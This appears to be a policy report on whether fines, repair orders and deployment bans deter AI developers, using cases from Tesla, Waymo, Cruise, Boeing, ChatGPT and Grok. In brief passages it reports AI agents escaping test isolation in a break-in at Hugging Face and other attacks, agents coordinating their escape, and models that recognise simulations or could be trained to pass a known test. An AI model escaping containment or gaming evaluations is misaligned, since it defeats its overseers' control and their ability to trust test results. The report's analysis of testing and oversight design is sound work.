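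The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company that supplies a general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's highest fines, 7% of revenue or €35 million, are for banned uses of AI such as social scoring.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's was reportedly $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The table shows how long each company, at that pace, would take to bring in revenue equal to the maximum fine.

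| Maximum fine | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: $1 million per violation | 8 minutes | 13 minutes |
| RAISE Act: $3 million for a repeated violation | 23 minutes | 40 minutes |
| EU AI Act: 3% of a year's revenue | 11 days (about $2 billion) | 11 days (about $1.2 billion) |

Because revenue is not profit, the table may understate how much a fine would hurt a company that is losing money. A fine would also hurt smaller companies more. SB 53's penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a company just over that line would need more than 17 hours to take in $1 million.

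The European maximum is also lower than it looks for a fast-growing company, because it depends on the previous financial year's revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, which is $5.6 billion at an annual rate, and 3% of that is $168 million. By the third quarter of 2026, the company was taking in more than $168 million a day.

In the example of the $20 million precaution, a guaranteed $1 million fine after an incident would increase the expected saving from prevention by $80,000 (0.08 × $1 million). A $1.2 billion fine would increase it by $96 million, more than enough to justify the precaution. But the Commission would have to impose a fine at or near the maximum, and the developer would have to expect that in advance.

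The laws also don't fine a developer simply for causing harm. SB 53 penalizes a developer that fails to publish or submit required documents, makes certain false statements, doesn't report a critical incident or breaks its own published safety framework. A developer that writes an undemanding framework and follows it could cause a serious accident without owing a penalty under this law. To fine a company, the European Commission must likewise show that the company intentionally or negligently broke one of the AI Act's rules or failed to cooperate with an investigation.

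Small fines may still be useful. The paper mills responded to fines averaging $48,000, probably because each one showed that the regulator was serious. The first penalty under SB 53 could have a similar effect on other developers, especially if they feared that larger lawsuits would follow. But it would be more likely to improve their reporting than their safety, because the law mostly requires reporting.

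### Meta's $42 billion

The largest penalties for AI developers may come from older, more general laws. *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) describes two cases against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by American states about its products' effects on teenagers' mental health. In October it received a $25 billion penalty after a jury found it had misled users about Facebook's privacy practices. That case arose from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

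Either amount is far more than the Commission could fine Anthropic or OpenAI at their current revenue. Meta expects to win its appeal against the $25 billion penalty, and legal experts think a court will probably reduce it. An AI developer therefore can't tell from this case how much it would have to pay for similar conduct.

Many of the facts about Cambridge Analytica came out nearly ten years before the penalty. A delay that long weakens deterrence even if the company eventually pays in full. If a company discounts future payments at 10% a year, $25 billion due in ten years is equivalent to about $9.6 billion today ($25 billion ÷ 1.1¹⁰). The managers who made the decision may also have left by then. Olson points out that a product can spread around the world before a court decides whether its safeguards were adequate.

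AI developers may face legal consequences sooner than Meta did. Olson attributes much of Meta's earlier protection to Section 230, a 1996 law that shields internet platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Legal experts say it doesn't cover AI models, which produce their own content. California sued OpenAI four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, although a judgment could take years.

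One enormous penalty may also deter less than a series of smaller ones. Suppose AI developers responded to a fine as the paper mills did, with 64% fewer violations in the first year, 27% fewer in the second, and no reduction after that. One fine every ten years would prevent about 9% of violations ((64% + 27%) ÷ 10). One every two years would prevent about 46% ((64% + 27%) ÷ 2), even if none of the fines was unusually large.

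## Do orders to repair a product or reform a company work?

A remediation mandate is a binding order to repair a product or reform the company that made it. Unlike a fine, it doesn't leave the company to decide what, if anything, to change. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, for example, a court could order the developer to retrain it, hire more safety staff, and pay an outsider to oversee them.

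An order to repair a product or reform a company, like any other correction, deters harm only through the avoidable cost it adds. A patch costs about the same whether a regulator orders it or the company chooses to write it, so the prospect of an order to patch adds very little cost. An order to keep the product off the market until the patch works can cost the company far more.

Reforming a company can also be expensive. In 2019 Walmart agreed to pay American prosecutors $137 million over violations of the law against foreign bribery. Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment: Corporate Criminal Prosecution and Corporate Misconduct*, reports that Walmart put the cost of its internal investigations and better compliance at more than $900 million. But only part of such spending is a penalty, because the company should have been paying for good compliance anyway.

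### Tesla's Autopilot recall

The closest precedent for an order to correct an AI model is a recall of cars that partly or fully drive themselves. The fault is in how the software behaves, the company can change it remotely, and a regulator has tried to find out whether the change worked. American carmakers usually file recalls themselves, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car safety regulator, can order a recall and often presses carmakers to file one.

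Tesla's Autopilot steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead while the driver supervises. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes an analysis of 956 crashes. The agency excluded about half, for instance because another driver was at fault or Autopilot was off. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. Most of the others involved slippery roads or drivers who had accidentally switched off the steering. Fourteen people died in the 467 crashes. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot made drivers confident but did too little to keep them watching the road.

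After several discussions with the agency, Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five changes in the software update:

- an optional setting that makes it more obvious when Autopilot's steering has switched off
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and similar controls off the highway
- closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on
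- a one-week suspension from Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention
- larger warnings, higher on the screen, in two of the models

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation because Tesla had recalled the cars, and opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counts 20 crashes in cars with the update, all of the kinds the agency had investigated. One of the update's changes was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could turn it on and off. When NHTSA's engineers covered the camera that watches the driver, they could find no difference in when the warnings began. Tesla had also released separate updates for related problems, including skidding on wet roads, and NHTSA wanted to know why the company had left them out of the recall.

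Phil Koopman, who studies the safety of automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, thought Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy" to see what it could get away with, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*. The optional setting supports his view. The 20 crashes are harder to interpret without knowing how far people had driven. They would amount to one crash every 10 million miles if drivers had used the updated Autopilot for 200 million miles, but one every 100 million if they had used it for 2 billion. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for its weekly mileage with and without the update.

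The agency could fine Tesla up to $27,168 a day for each failure to answer, with a maximum of about $136 million. At that rate, the fine for a single unanswered question would take almost 14 years to reach the maximum. In its letter, the agency threatened these fines for withholding information, not for a repair that didn't work. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion by the start of December 2026.

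### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers usually have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, after one of its cars stopped for a bus and then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars could stop for a bus and then set off again before it had turned off its lights or folded away its stop arm.

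Waymo owned all the affected cars, so it could update every one without waiting for customers to act. It finished the updates on 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December, so the recall recorded a repair that Waymo had already made.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had already counted 19 incidents and written that Waymo's updates "are clearly not working as intended", according to Government Technology. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at the times the district had requested, and whether it planned a recall. In January 2026, after the recall, at least two more incidents occurred in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends changes, began looking for the cause.

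In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of Waymo's repair, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

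The update may have reduced how often incidents happened even if most of them came after it. Suppose Waymo's cars passed 10 buses illegally in the 13 school weeks before the update and 15 in the 30 school weeks after it. Then 60% of the incidents came after the update, but the weekly rate fell from about 0.8 to 0.5. NHTSA hasn't published the total, so outsiders can't calculate the real rate. Still, the agency described "a large number" of incidents, and the recall was supposed to remove the fault rather than reduce it.

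Waymo handled a later fault differently. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 cars that could enter freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). In late November it recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars for driving into closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that it also recalled them for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

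*Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that this time Waymo had no final repair for the freeway fault and was keeping its cars off freeways until it had one. Waymo loses freeway trips every week it goes without a repair, so it has a reason to finish quickly and to look for the next fault before it has to give up another part of its business. The school-bus recall caused no such loss, because Waymo had installed the update before filing.

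### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered some companies to delete models built with improperly obtained data. Its 2021 order against Everalbum involved Ever, a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had used faces from users' photos to develop facial recognition without proper consent, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with them. In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose weight-loss app had collected children's data without their parents' permission. WW also paid $1.5 million.

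If a company had to delete only the data it wrongly took, it could keep the model it trained on that data. Deleting the model as well removes that gain. A developer that expects to lose a model worth $300 million has a strong reason to check where its training data came from.

But like the "robot death penalty", deletion may cost a company far more or far less than the harm it caused. A developer might train a large model on billions of documents, a few thousand of which it had no right to use. A court might refuse to destroy the whole model over those few thousand, and developers who expected this would have little reason to fear deletion.

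An order also has to cover models derived from the original. Otherwise, a developer could use the original model's answers to train a new one, then delete the original and keep most of its abilities. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, nobody can delete all the copies.

Deleting a model is a better remedy for a fault caused by its training data than for one caused by careless management. Destroying the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face would not have improved the isolation of OpenAI's next test. It would also have destroyed evidence that investigators might need. OpenAI encrypted the model instead, which preserved that evidence.

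### Counting repeat offenders

American prosecutors often try to reform companies through a deferred prosecution agreement. They suspend criminal charges while the company pays a penalty and makes changes, and drop the charges if it complies. In a non-prosecution agreement, they never file the charges. Prosecutors began to use both kinds of agreement much more after Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm prosecuted in the Enron scandal, collapsed and 28,000 people lost their jobs. They hoped to punish companies without hurting innocent employees.

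In *Soft on Corporate Crime*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Claypool (2019) counted 535 agreements since 1992. Thirty-eight companies faced new federal criminal enforcement after signing one. Of these, 24 received at least one more agreement, and 25 pleaded guilty to later crimes. Claypool concludes that the agreements don't stop companies from breaking the law again.

The number of companies that offend again after signing an agreement isn't enough to show whether the agreements reduce repeat offending, because we don't know how many of those companies would have offended again after a conviction. Suppose 400 companies sign agreements and 38 offend again. If 60 would have offended again after pleading guilty, the agreements reduced the number of repeat offenders by 22. If only 20 would have, the agreements increased it by 18.

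The repeat offenders were also unusually large. Thirty-six had appeared on the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 biggest public companies, and half were banks or other financial companies. A bank with 200,000 employees has many more chances to break the law than a factory with 200. Prosecutors also tend to offer agreements to bigger companies. In Shirley's study, companies that received agreements had average assets of about $75 billion, compared with $28 billion for companies that pleaded guilty.

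The count could also understate repeat offending. It leaves out undiscovered crimes, and 81 of the 535 agreements were with Swiss banks under a single tax programme, which makes repeat offenders look like a smaller share of the total.

Claypool's figures on broken agreements are more useful. Prosecutors punished only seven breaches, about 1% of all agreements, by extending four agreements and prosecuting three companies. Most companies may have kept their promises, so a better comparison is with the 21 repeat offenders that faced new criminal enforcement during an agreement or within 18 months of its end. Prosecutors punished none of them for a breach. Some may not have committed the new crime while the agreement was in force, but a company could reasonably conclude from this record that the threat of prosecution was weak. Prosecutors have since declared at least one more company in breach,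 the aircraft maker Boeing in 2024.

### Agreements and guilty pleas compared

Unlike Claypool's count, Shirley's study compares companies that signed agreements with companies that pleaded guilty. She collected 127 agreements and 85 guilty pleas by American public companies between 2001 and 2018, then tested whether the change in a company's record after its first settlement differed between the two groups. This method controls for constant differences between companies, such as a bank being in a riskier business than a grocer.

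The table shows how the chance of misconduct in a given year changed after a settlement, in percentage points.

| Misconduct | Crimes that led to the settlement | After an agreement | After a guilty plea | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal crime | All | −14 | +2 | Yes |
| Federal crime | Financial only | −18 | −21 | No |
| Accounting misconduct | All | −8 | 0 | No |
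| Accounting misconduct | Financial only | −10 | +8 | Yes |
| Breaking other regulations | All | +7 | 0 | No |
| Breaking other regulations | Financial only | +9 | +15 | No |

The first row is the best evidence that agreements work. Companies committed fewer federal crimes after an agreement, but not after a guilty plea. This advantage disappears among companies that had committed financial crimes, but that estimate is very uncertain because only 18 of the 111 financial cases ended in a guilty plea. In the summary, Shirley describes agreements as worse than guilty pleas at preventing breaches of other regulations, but neither difference in the table is statistically significant.

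The companies that signed agreements had committed very different crimes from those that pleaded guilty. Prosecutors settled 38 of 43 foreign bribery cases with agreements, but 30 of 34 environmental cases with guilty pleas. Shirley counts each year in which a company committed a crime that prosecutors later charged, and seems to include the crime that led to the settlement. If so, a company that had paid bribes for eight years would show a bigger improvement than one that had spilled oil once, whichever type of settlement each signed. Shirley claims only an association, since prosecutors don't publish why they choose one type of settlement over the other.

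She also couldn't identify which reforms helped. Eighty-eight of the agreements required a new or better compliance programme, 36 an independent monitor and 19 a compliance overseer. None of these requirements had a clear additional effect on later crime.

### What happens when the monitor leaves

A monitor is an outsider, often a former prosecutor, whom the company pays to work inside it and check its reforms. *Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) studied 193 agreements with public companies, a third of which required a monitor. While the monitor was there, these companies committed 18% to 25% fewer violations than companies whose agreements didn't require one. After the monitor left, violations returned to their earlier level.

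Gallo and colleagues found an effect where Shirley did not, perhaps because they counted much more common events. The companies they studied averaged 46 violations each over the period, including civil and regulatory ones, while a second federal prosecution is rare. A monitor could prevent many small violations without clearly changing the number of prosecutions.

Prosecutors were more likely to require a monitor after severe misconduct and less likely to if the company had reported itself. Gallo and colleagues therefore compared companies with similar agreements and management, and found the same result. They also checked whether regulators had become less strict while a monitor was present. The number of environmental inspections didn't fall, which makes that explanation less likely.

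The temporary improvement looks more like deterrence than rehabilitation. If monitors had changed how a company works, some of the benefit should have remained after they left. Employees may instead have behaved better because somebody was likely to catch them. Some evidence suggested that change lasted longer under monitors who were experienced or who stayed longer.

Companies have reasons to avoid a monitor. The direct costs were roughly 2% of net income, and companies with monitors went on to produce fewer patented inventions, even after the monitor left. An AI developer might worry more about an outsider reading its internal messages for three years than about SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation. The threat of a monitor may also encourage companies to report their own misconduct, because doing so makes a monitor less likely.

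### Who pays for the reforms

Deferred prosecution agreements may hurt companies more than the agreements' reputation for leniency suggests. In a preliminary draft, *The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance*, De Franco, Small and Wahid (2019) compared 109 companies that had signed agreements with 496 that the government had prosecuted. After three years, shareholders' returns were 21.4 percentage points lower for the companies with agreements. Their sales growth was 11.2 percentage points lower, and their staff growth was 11 points lower.

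If the agreements caused these losses, other companies have good reason to avoid them. But prosecutors were supposed to be protecting innocent employees, and these companies ended up employing fewer people. The comparison has the same weakness as Shirley's, because companies that receive agreements differ from those that don't. Some companies may also have lost sales because they stopped breaking the law, which would be a sign of success. For example, a builder that stops paying bribes will probably win fewer contracts. De Franco and colleagues did not measure later misconduct, so their results don't show whether the reforms worked.

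### Facebook's repeated orders

An order can deter by making the next violation more expensive. The FTC usually can't fine a company the first time it deceives consumers, but it can fine a company that breaks an order. In 2012 it finalised an order that barred Facebook from misleading users about privacy. Facebook also had to run a privacy programme and pay for an outside assessment every two years for 20 years.

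The assessments did not work well. In 2017 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers told the FTC that Facebook's privacy controls had been effective over the two years to February 2017. But Facebook had learned during that period, in December 2015, that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data.

In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had begun breaking the order within months. The company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, and to accept a stricter order with a more powerful assessor. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had also broken this order, based partly on gaps the new assessor had found in the privacy programme. The agency proposed to bar the company from profiting from the data of users under 18, and from launching new products until the assessor confirmed its compliance. Meta disputed the allegations and challenged the FTC's authority in court.

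As with Claypool's count, nobody knows what would have happened without the orders. But Facebook's history shows why the first order was a weak deterrent. The assessor missed a serious failure, and about seven years passed before Facebook paid a penalty for breaking its promises. The second assessor reported problems within a few years, which suggests better checking was possible.

### What an order to correct an AI model would need

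California wants a court to order OpenAI to stop its allegedly unlawful practices. If the order only required OpenAI to test its models safely, the two sides could argue for years about what that meant. An order with a measurable standard might require that agents fail to escape in a set number of trials.

If agents escape in one trial in 1,000, there is about a 5% chance of seeing no escapes in 3,000 trials (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so seeing none would be fairly good evidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000. Even at a rate of one in 1,000, a run with 1,200 agents, roughly the number on the message board in July, would produce about one escape on average. An agent that finds a way out can also tell the others, so the trials would have to let agents work together as they did in July.

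The order should also depend on how much harm the fault can do. A chatbot that occasionally gives the wrong date for a battle shouldn't have to go through 3,000 trials. NHTSA doesn't demand a repair for every complaint either. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed the four-year-old inquiry in July 2026 because it had found little danger to drivers.

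The court or regulator should choose someone other than the developer to run the test, even if the developer pays for it. Under the Texas cure period, by contrast, the company supplies the evidence of its own repair. A developer that knew the exact test could train its model to pass without fixing the wider fault. Some models also seem to recognise simulations, so the examiner would need records from ordinary use, much as NHTSA wanted Tesla's mileage and crash data from real roads. The record of corporate monitors suggests that checks should continue after the model passes, at times the developer can't predict.

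Finally, a failed repair has to cost the developer money. Suppose a thorough repair costs $15 million and works 90% of the time, while a quick one costs $3 million and works 40% of the time. If nobody punishes failure, the developer saves $12 million by choosing the quick repair. The thorough repair lowers the chance of failure by 50 percentage points, so a penalty above $24 million ($12 million ÷ 0.50) would make it cheaper on average. If the examiner caught only half of the failed repairs, the penalty would have to exceed $48 million.

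A court could impose a similar cost without a fine by keeping the model off the market until it passed a test. A developer earning $10 million a day from the model would lose $24 million in about two and a half days. But the examiner would have to work quickly, because a developer that had repaired its model well would also lose $10 million for each day it waited to be tested.

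## Do bans and suspensions change what companies do?

A deployment ban stops a company from offering or using a product for a fixed period or until an authority is satisfied that the product is safe. It incapacitates, but it can also deter, because the company loses money every day its product is off the market.

A ban costs a developer more the more its product earns, whereas a fixed fine stays the same. A 30-day ban costs $300,000 if the model earns $10,000 a day, and $300 million if it earns $10 million a day.

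An open-ended ban also gives the company a reason to finish a proper repair quickly, whereas a fine stays the same however long the repair takes. Waymo had the same reason when it kept its cars off freeways. A banned company might also spend money lobbying the authority.

### Who bears the cost

Customers lose from a ban too. If a model earns its developer $10 million a day and is worth $15 million a day to customers beyond what they pay for it, a 24-day ban costs the developer $240 million and its customers $360 million. A $240 million fine would deter the developer just as much without hurting its customers, and the government could spend the money. Becker preferred fines for this reason.

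A ban makes more sense when leaving the product on the market would be dangerous. The ban in this example costs $25 million a day in total, so if an incident would cause $500 million of harm, protection alone justifies the ban when the chance of an incident is at least 5% a day ($25 million ÷ $500 million). If customers can switch to an equally good model, they lose very little, and rivals earn much of the profit the banned developer loses. The ban then costs society far less, but the developer still loses the full $10 million a day.

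### Five bans compared

The table compares bans on Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors (GM); Boeing's 737 MAX airliner; ChatGPT; facial recognition at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid; and Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

| Ban | Trigger | Duration | Cost to the company | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, California | A car dragged a pedestrian, and regulators did not get the full story | October 2023 until GM gave up on the taxis in December 2024 | About $500 million of restructuring in the first few months | $2.1 million |
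| 737 MAX, United States | Two crashes that killed 346 people | 20 months | More than $18 billion | $243.6 million criminal penalty |
| ChatGPT, Italy | A data leak and doubts about privacy and children's access | 4 weeks | Probably less than €1 million in Italian sales | €15 million, which OpenAI appealed |
| Facial recognition at Rite Aid | False accusations of shoplifting | 5 years from December 2023 | Close to nothing | None |
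| Grok, Indonesia | Sexualised images of women and children | 22 days | Unknown | None reported |

The first two bans cost the companies far more than their fines did. The ban on ChatGPT probably cost OpenAI less than its fine, because the company had only just begun selling subscriptions in Italy.

### Cruise's permits

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (Silicon Republic, *California suspends Cruise's robotaxi permit over safety risks*, 2023). Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because the company had failed to disclose full details of the collision, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless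 Taxis in San Francisco*.

The suspension had no end date. In its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the California DMV said it would restore the permits only when Cruise had met its requirements "to the department's satisfaction". Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver behind the wheel.

Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide two days later. Its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. A law firm Cruise hired found that employees had tried to play regulators the full video over a poor internet connection, and had not told them about the dragging. Three agencies later penalised the company a total of $2.1 million, all for what it had left out of its reports and briefings.

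By that measure, the suspension cost more than 200 times as much as the fines. But some of the restructuring might have happened anyway, since Cruise was losing billions of dollars before the crash. GM stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, citing the time and money they would need and growing competition. Cruise had returned to California's roads with human drivers but never regained its driverless permits, so it's unknown whether the ban made its driverless taxis safer.

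Other companies could still learn from the case. Cruise lost its permits partly because it gave an incomplete account of the crash, so a competitor in the same position has a strong reason to tell the regulator everything immediately.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty readings led to a crash off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air safety regulator, grounded the plane three days after the second crash. In January 2020, while the planes were still grounded, Boeing expected the crisis to cost more than $18 billion, including compensation to airlines and the expense of building planes more slowly.

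A year later, Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement over a charge that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The company agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, and the crisis cost Boeing over 70 times as much.

The FAA required new software and pilot training before it let the MAX carry passengers again, rather than relying on Boeing's word that the plane was fixed. The head of the FAA also flew the plane himself first. Since then, no MAX is known to have crashed because of MCAS.

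The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX forced Boeing to repair one design fault, but even after losing $18 billion, the company did not check every plane properly. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it in place.

### ChatGPT in Italy

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and did not check users' ages, and the authority doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI blocked users in Italy, and the authority gave it a list of changes to make.

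Italian users regained access after four weeks. By then, OpenAI had explained more clearly how it used personal data, let people in Europe object to the use of their data in training, and begun asking Italian users to confirm their age. These were real changes, though a child could get past the age check by lying.

The €15 million fine came 20 months later. OpenAI called it nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, which puts that revenue at a little over €750,000. Even if OpenAI had earned all of it in a single month, the ban would have cost it less than €1 million in sales. OpenAI probably complied so quickly because it feared losing access to the rest of the European market, where other regulators had formed a joint task force on ChatGPT two weeks into the ban.

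The harm to customers is harder to judge. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky first found that after Italy blocked ChatGPT, programmers there produced about half as much for two working days, and more people in the country began using tools to get around the block. With a larger sample, they later found that less experienced programmers had briefly done more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones had become less productive at routine tasks.

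### Facial recognition at Rite Aid

Rite Aid used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods, and that staff searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In a December 2023 settlement, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance and agreed to delete the photos it had collected and any algorithms developed from them.

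Rite Aid paid no fine. It had stopped using the system three years before the ban, so the ban did not end any current use. The company closed all its stores in 2025, with about three years of the ban left.

The ban could still deter other shops, which learned that the FTC would hold them responsible for a system they had bought. But it gave the companies that sold such systems no direct reason to make them more accurate, because it applied to Rite Aid, which used the system, and left its suppliers free to sell to other shops.

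### Grok

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 because people were using it to make sexualised pictures of women and children from ordinary photographs. It was the first country to act directly against the chatbot, according to RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore. Ng and Tarigan (2026), in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, report that Malaysia blocked it too, and the Philippines soon followed.

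Musk's social network X, which offers Grok to its users, announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The blocks may have contributed to this decision, but British and Californian authorities had opened investigations the same week, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the blocks from that of the investigations.

All three countries then restored access. Malaysia had done so by 26 January, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). Indonesia followed on 1 February, after X committed in writing to improve the service and prevent misuse. Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* reports that the ministry would keep checking Grok and could suspend it again.

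Later reports suggest that these promises were not enough. *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes an investigation that found explicit AI-made images still on the platform in June. *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images* (Mullick, 2026) reports that, in the same month, Canada's privacy watchdog concluded that Grok had broken privacy law by enabling such images.

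Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November over the images, alleging inadequate safeguards, according to Outlook India's *Weak Safeguards Were A Feature* (2026). The states argue that the companies avoided safeguards when designing and launching the chatbot, according to The Star's *US states sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). The suits are therefore at least as much about the original launch as about what xAI did after the blocks.

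The FAA kept the MAX grounded until it had tested the repair, whereas Indonesia lifted its block in return for a written promise and planned to check afterwards. Once a company has its customers back, it has much less reason to finish the work, unless it believes the authority would impose a second ban.

### Whether companies believe the threat

Authorities may hesitate to impose a ban that would eliminate jobs, cut off customers or weaken the country. A company that expects them to hesitate will take the threat less seriously. If a ban would cost the company $600 million but its managers see only a 5% chance of one, they will treat the threat as a $30 million penalty (0.05 × $600 million).

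The FAA hesitated to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, the agency estimated that the planes would have about 15 more fatal crashes over their lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS, their flight-control software. The FAA let them keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. China and many other countries then grounded the plane before the United States did.

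A government can also back down after imposing a ban. In April 2018 the United States barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, for seven years because it had broken a settlement over illegal exports. ZTE shut down its main operations within a month. President Trump then said that too many jobs in China were being lost, and the government lifted the ban in July in return for a $1 billion penalty, $400 million held in reserve, and new management. Those terms were still a severe punishment, but other companies could see that even a ban capable of destroying a large company might be lifted through negotiation.

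Governments also rarely stop buying from their biggest suppliers. American agencies can exclude a company from federal contracts, usually for up to three years. In *FCPA Sanctions: Too Big to Debar?* (2011), the legal scholars Stevenson and Wagoner found that agencies almost never did this to large companies caught paying foreign bribes. The German engineering group Siemens paid American authorities $800 million over bribery in 2008 and kept its right to bid for federal contracts.

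When an agency does exclude a major supplier, it may need to make exceptions. In 2003 the US Air Force suspended three Boeing units from new contracts because Boeing had obtained a competitor's documents. The Air Force also moved about $1 billion of rocket launches to that competitor. The suspension lasted 20 months, but the Air Force granted waivers for work it needed. Boeing still lost a lot of business, so an exclusion with exceptions can be expensive for the supplier.

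Some of the fear behind this caution is exaggerated. Prosecutors often cite the collapse of Arthur Andersen. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), Gabriel Markoff tested whether that collapse was typical by looking at some 50 publicly traded companies convicted in the United States between 2001 and 2010. He found that none had failed because of its conviction.

With no failures among 50 convicted companies, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6% (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The companies were not a random sample. Prosecutors who worry about destroying a company tend to offer it an agreement, so those they convicted may have been the most likely to survive. Andersen was unusual because it depended on its clients' trust and a convicted firm could not audit public companies. An AI developer would be in a similar position if a conviction barred it from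 selling its main model, but most convictions have no such effect.

The threat of exclusion can also become less effective when authorities use it for the wrong reasons. In August 2026, a federal judge in California found no credible threat behind the US Defense Department's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The judge found that the decision was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government during contract negotiations, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. A developer that sees exclusion used this way learns to avoid criticising the government, which does not make its models safer.

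Courts can also block a ban before it changes anything. A Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August 2026 prohibited companies from letting users turn photos of identifiable people into realistic nude images. xAI challenged the law, and a federal appeals court had blocked it by early October, according to The Jakarta Post's *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

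Still, the bans on Cruise and the MAX show that regulators will sometimes act against large companies, at least once people have been hurt. A ban on a single AI developer is also easier to impose than one on a plane that airlines have already bought, because many customers could switch to a competitor's model within days. They couldn't switch if regulators banned every developer at once.

### Florida's request

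Two groups of plaintiffs have asked American courts to halt the development of new models. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed the first request on 28 September 2026, in the suit he brought against OpenAI in June. The suit seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land.

*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes the interim restrictions Uthmeier wants on OpenAI. The company would have to stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and stop misrepresenting how safe and accurate it is. ChatGPT would have to stop prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. As evidence, Uthmeier cites the break-in at Hugging Face and several other attacks by OpenAI's agents.

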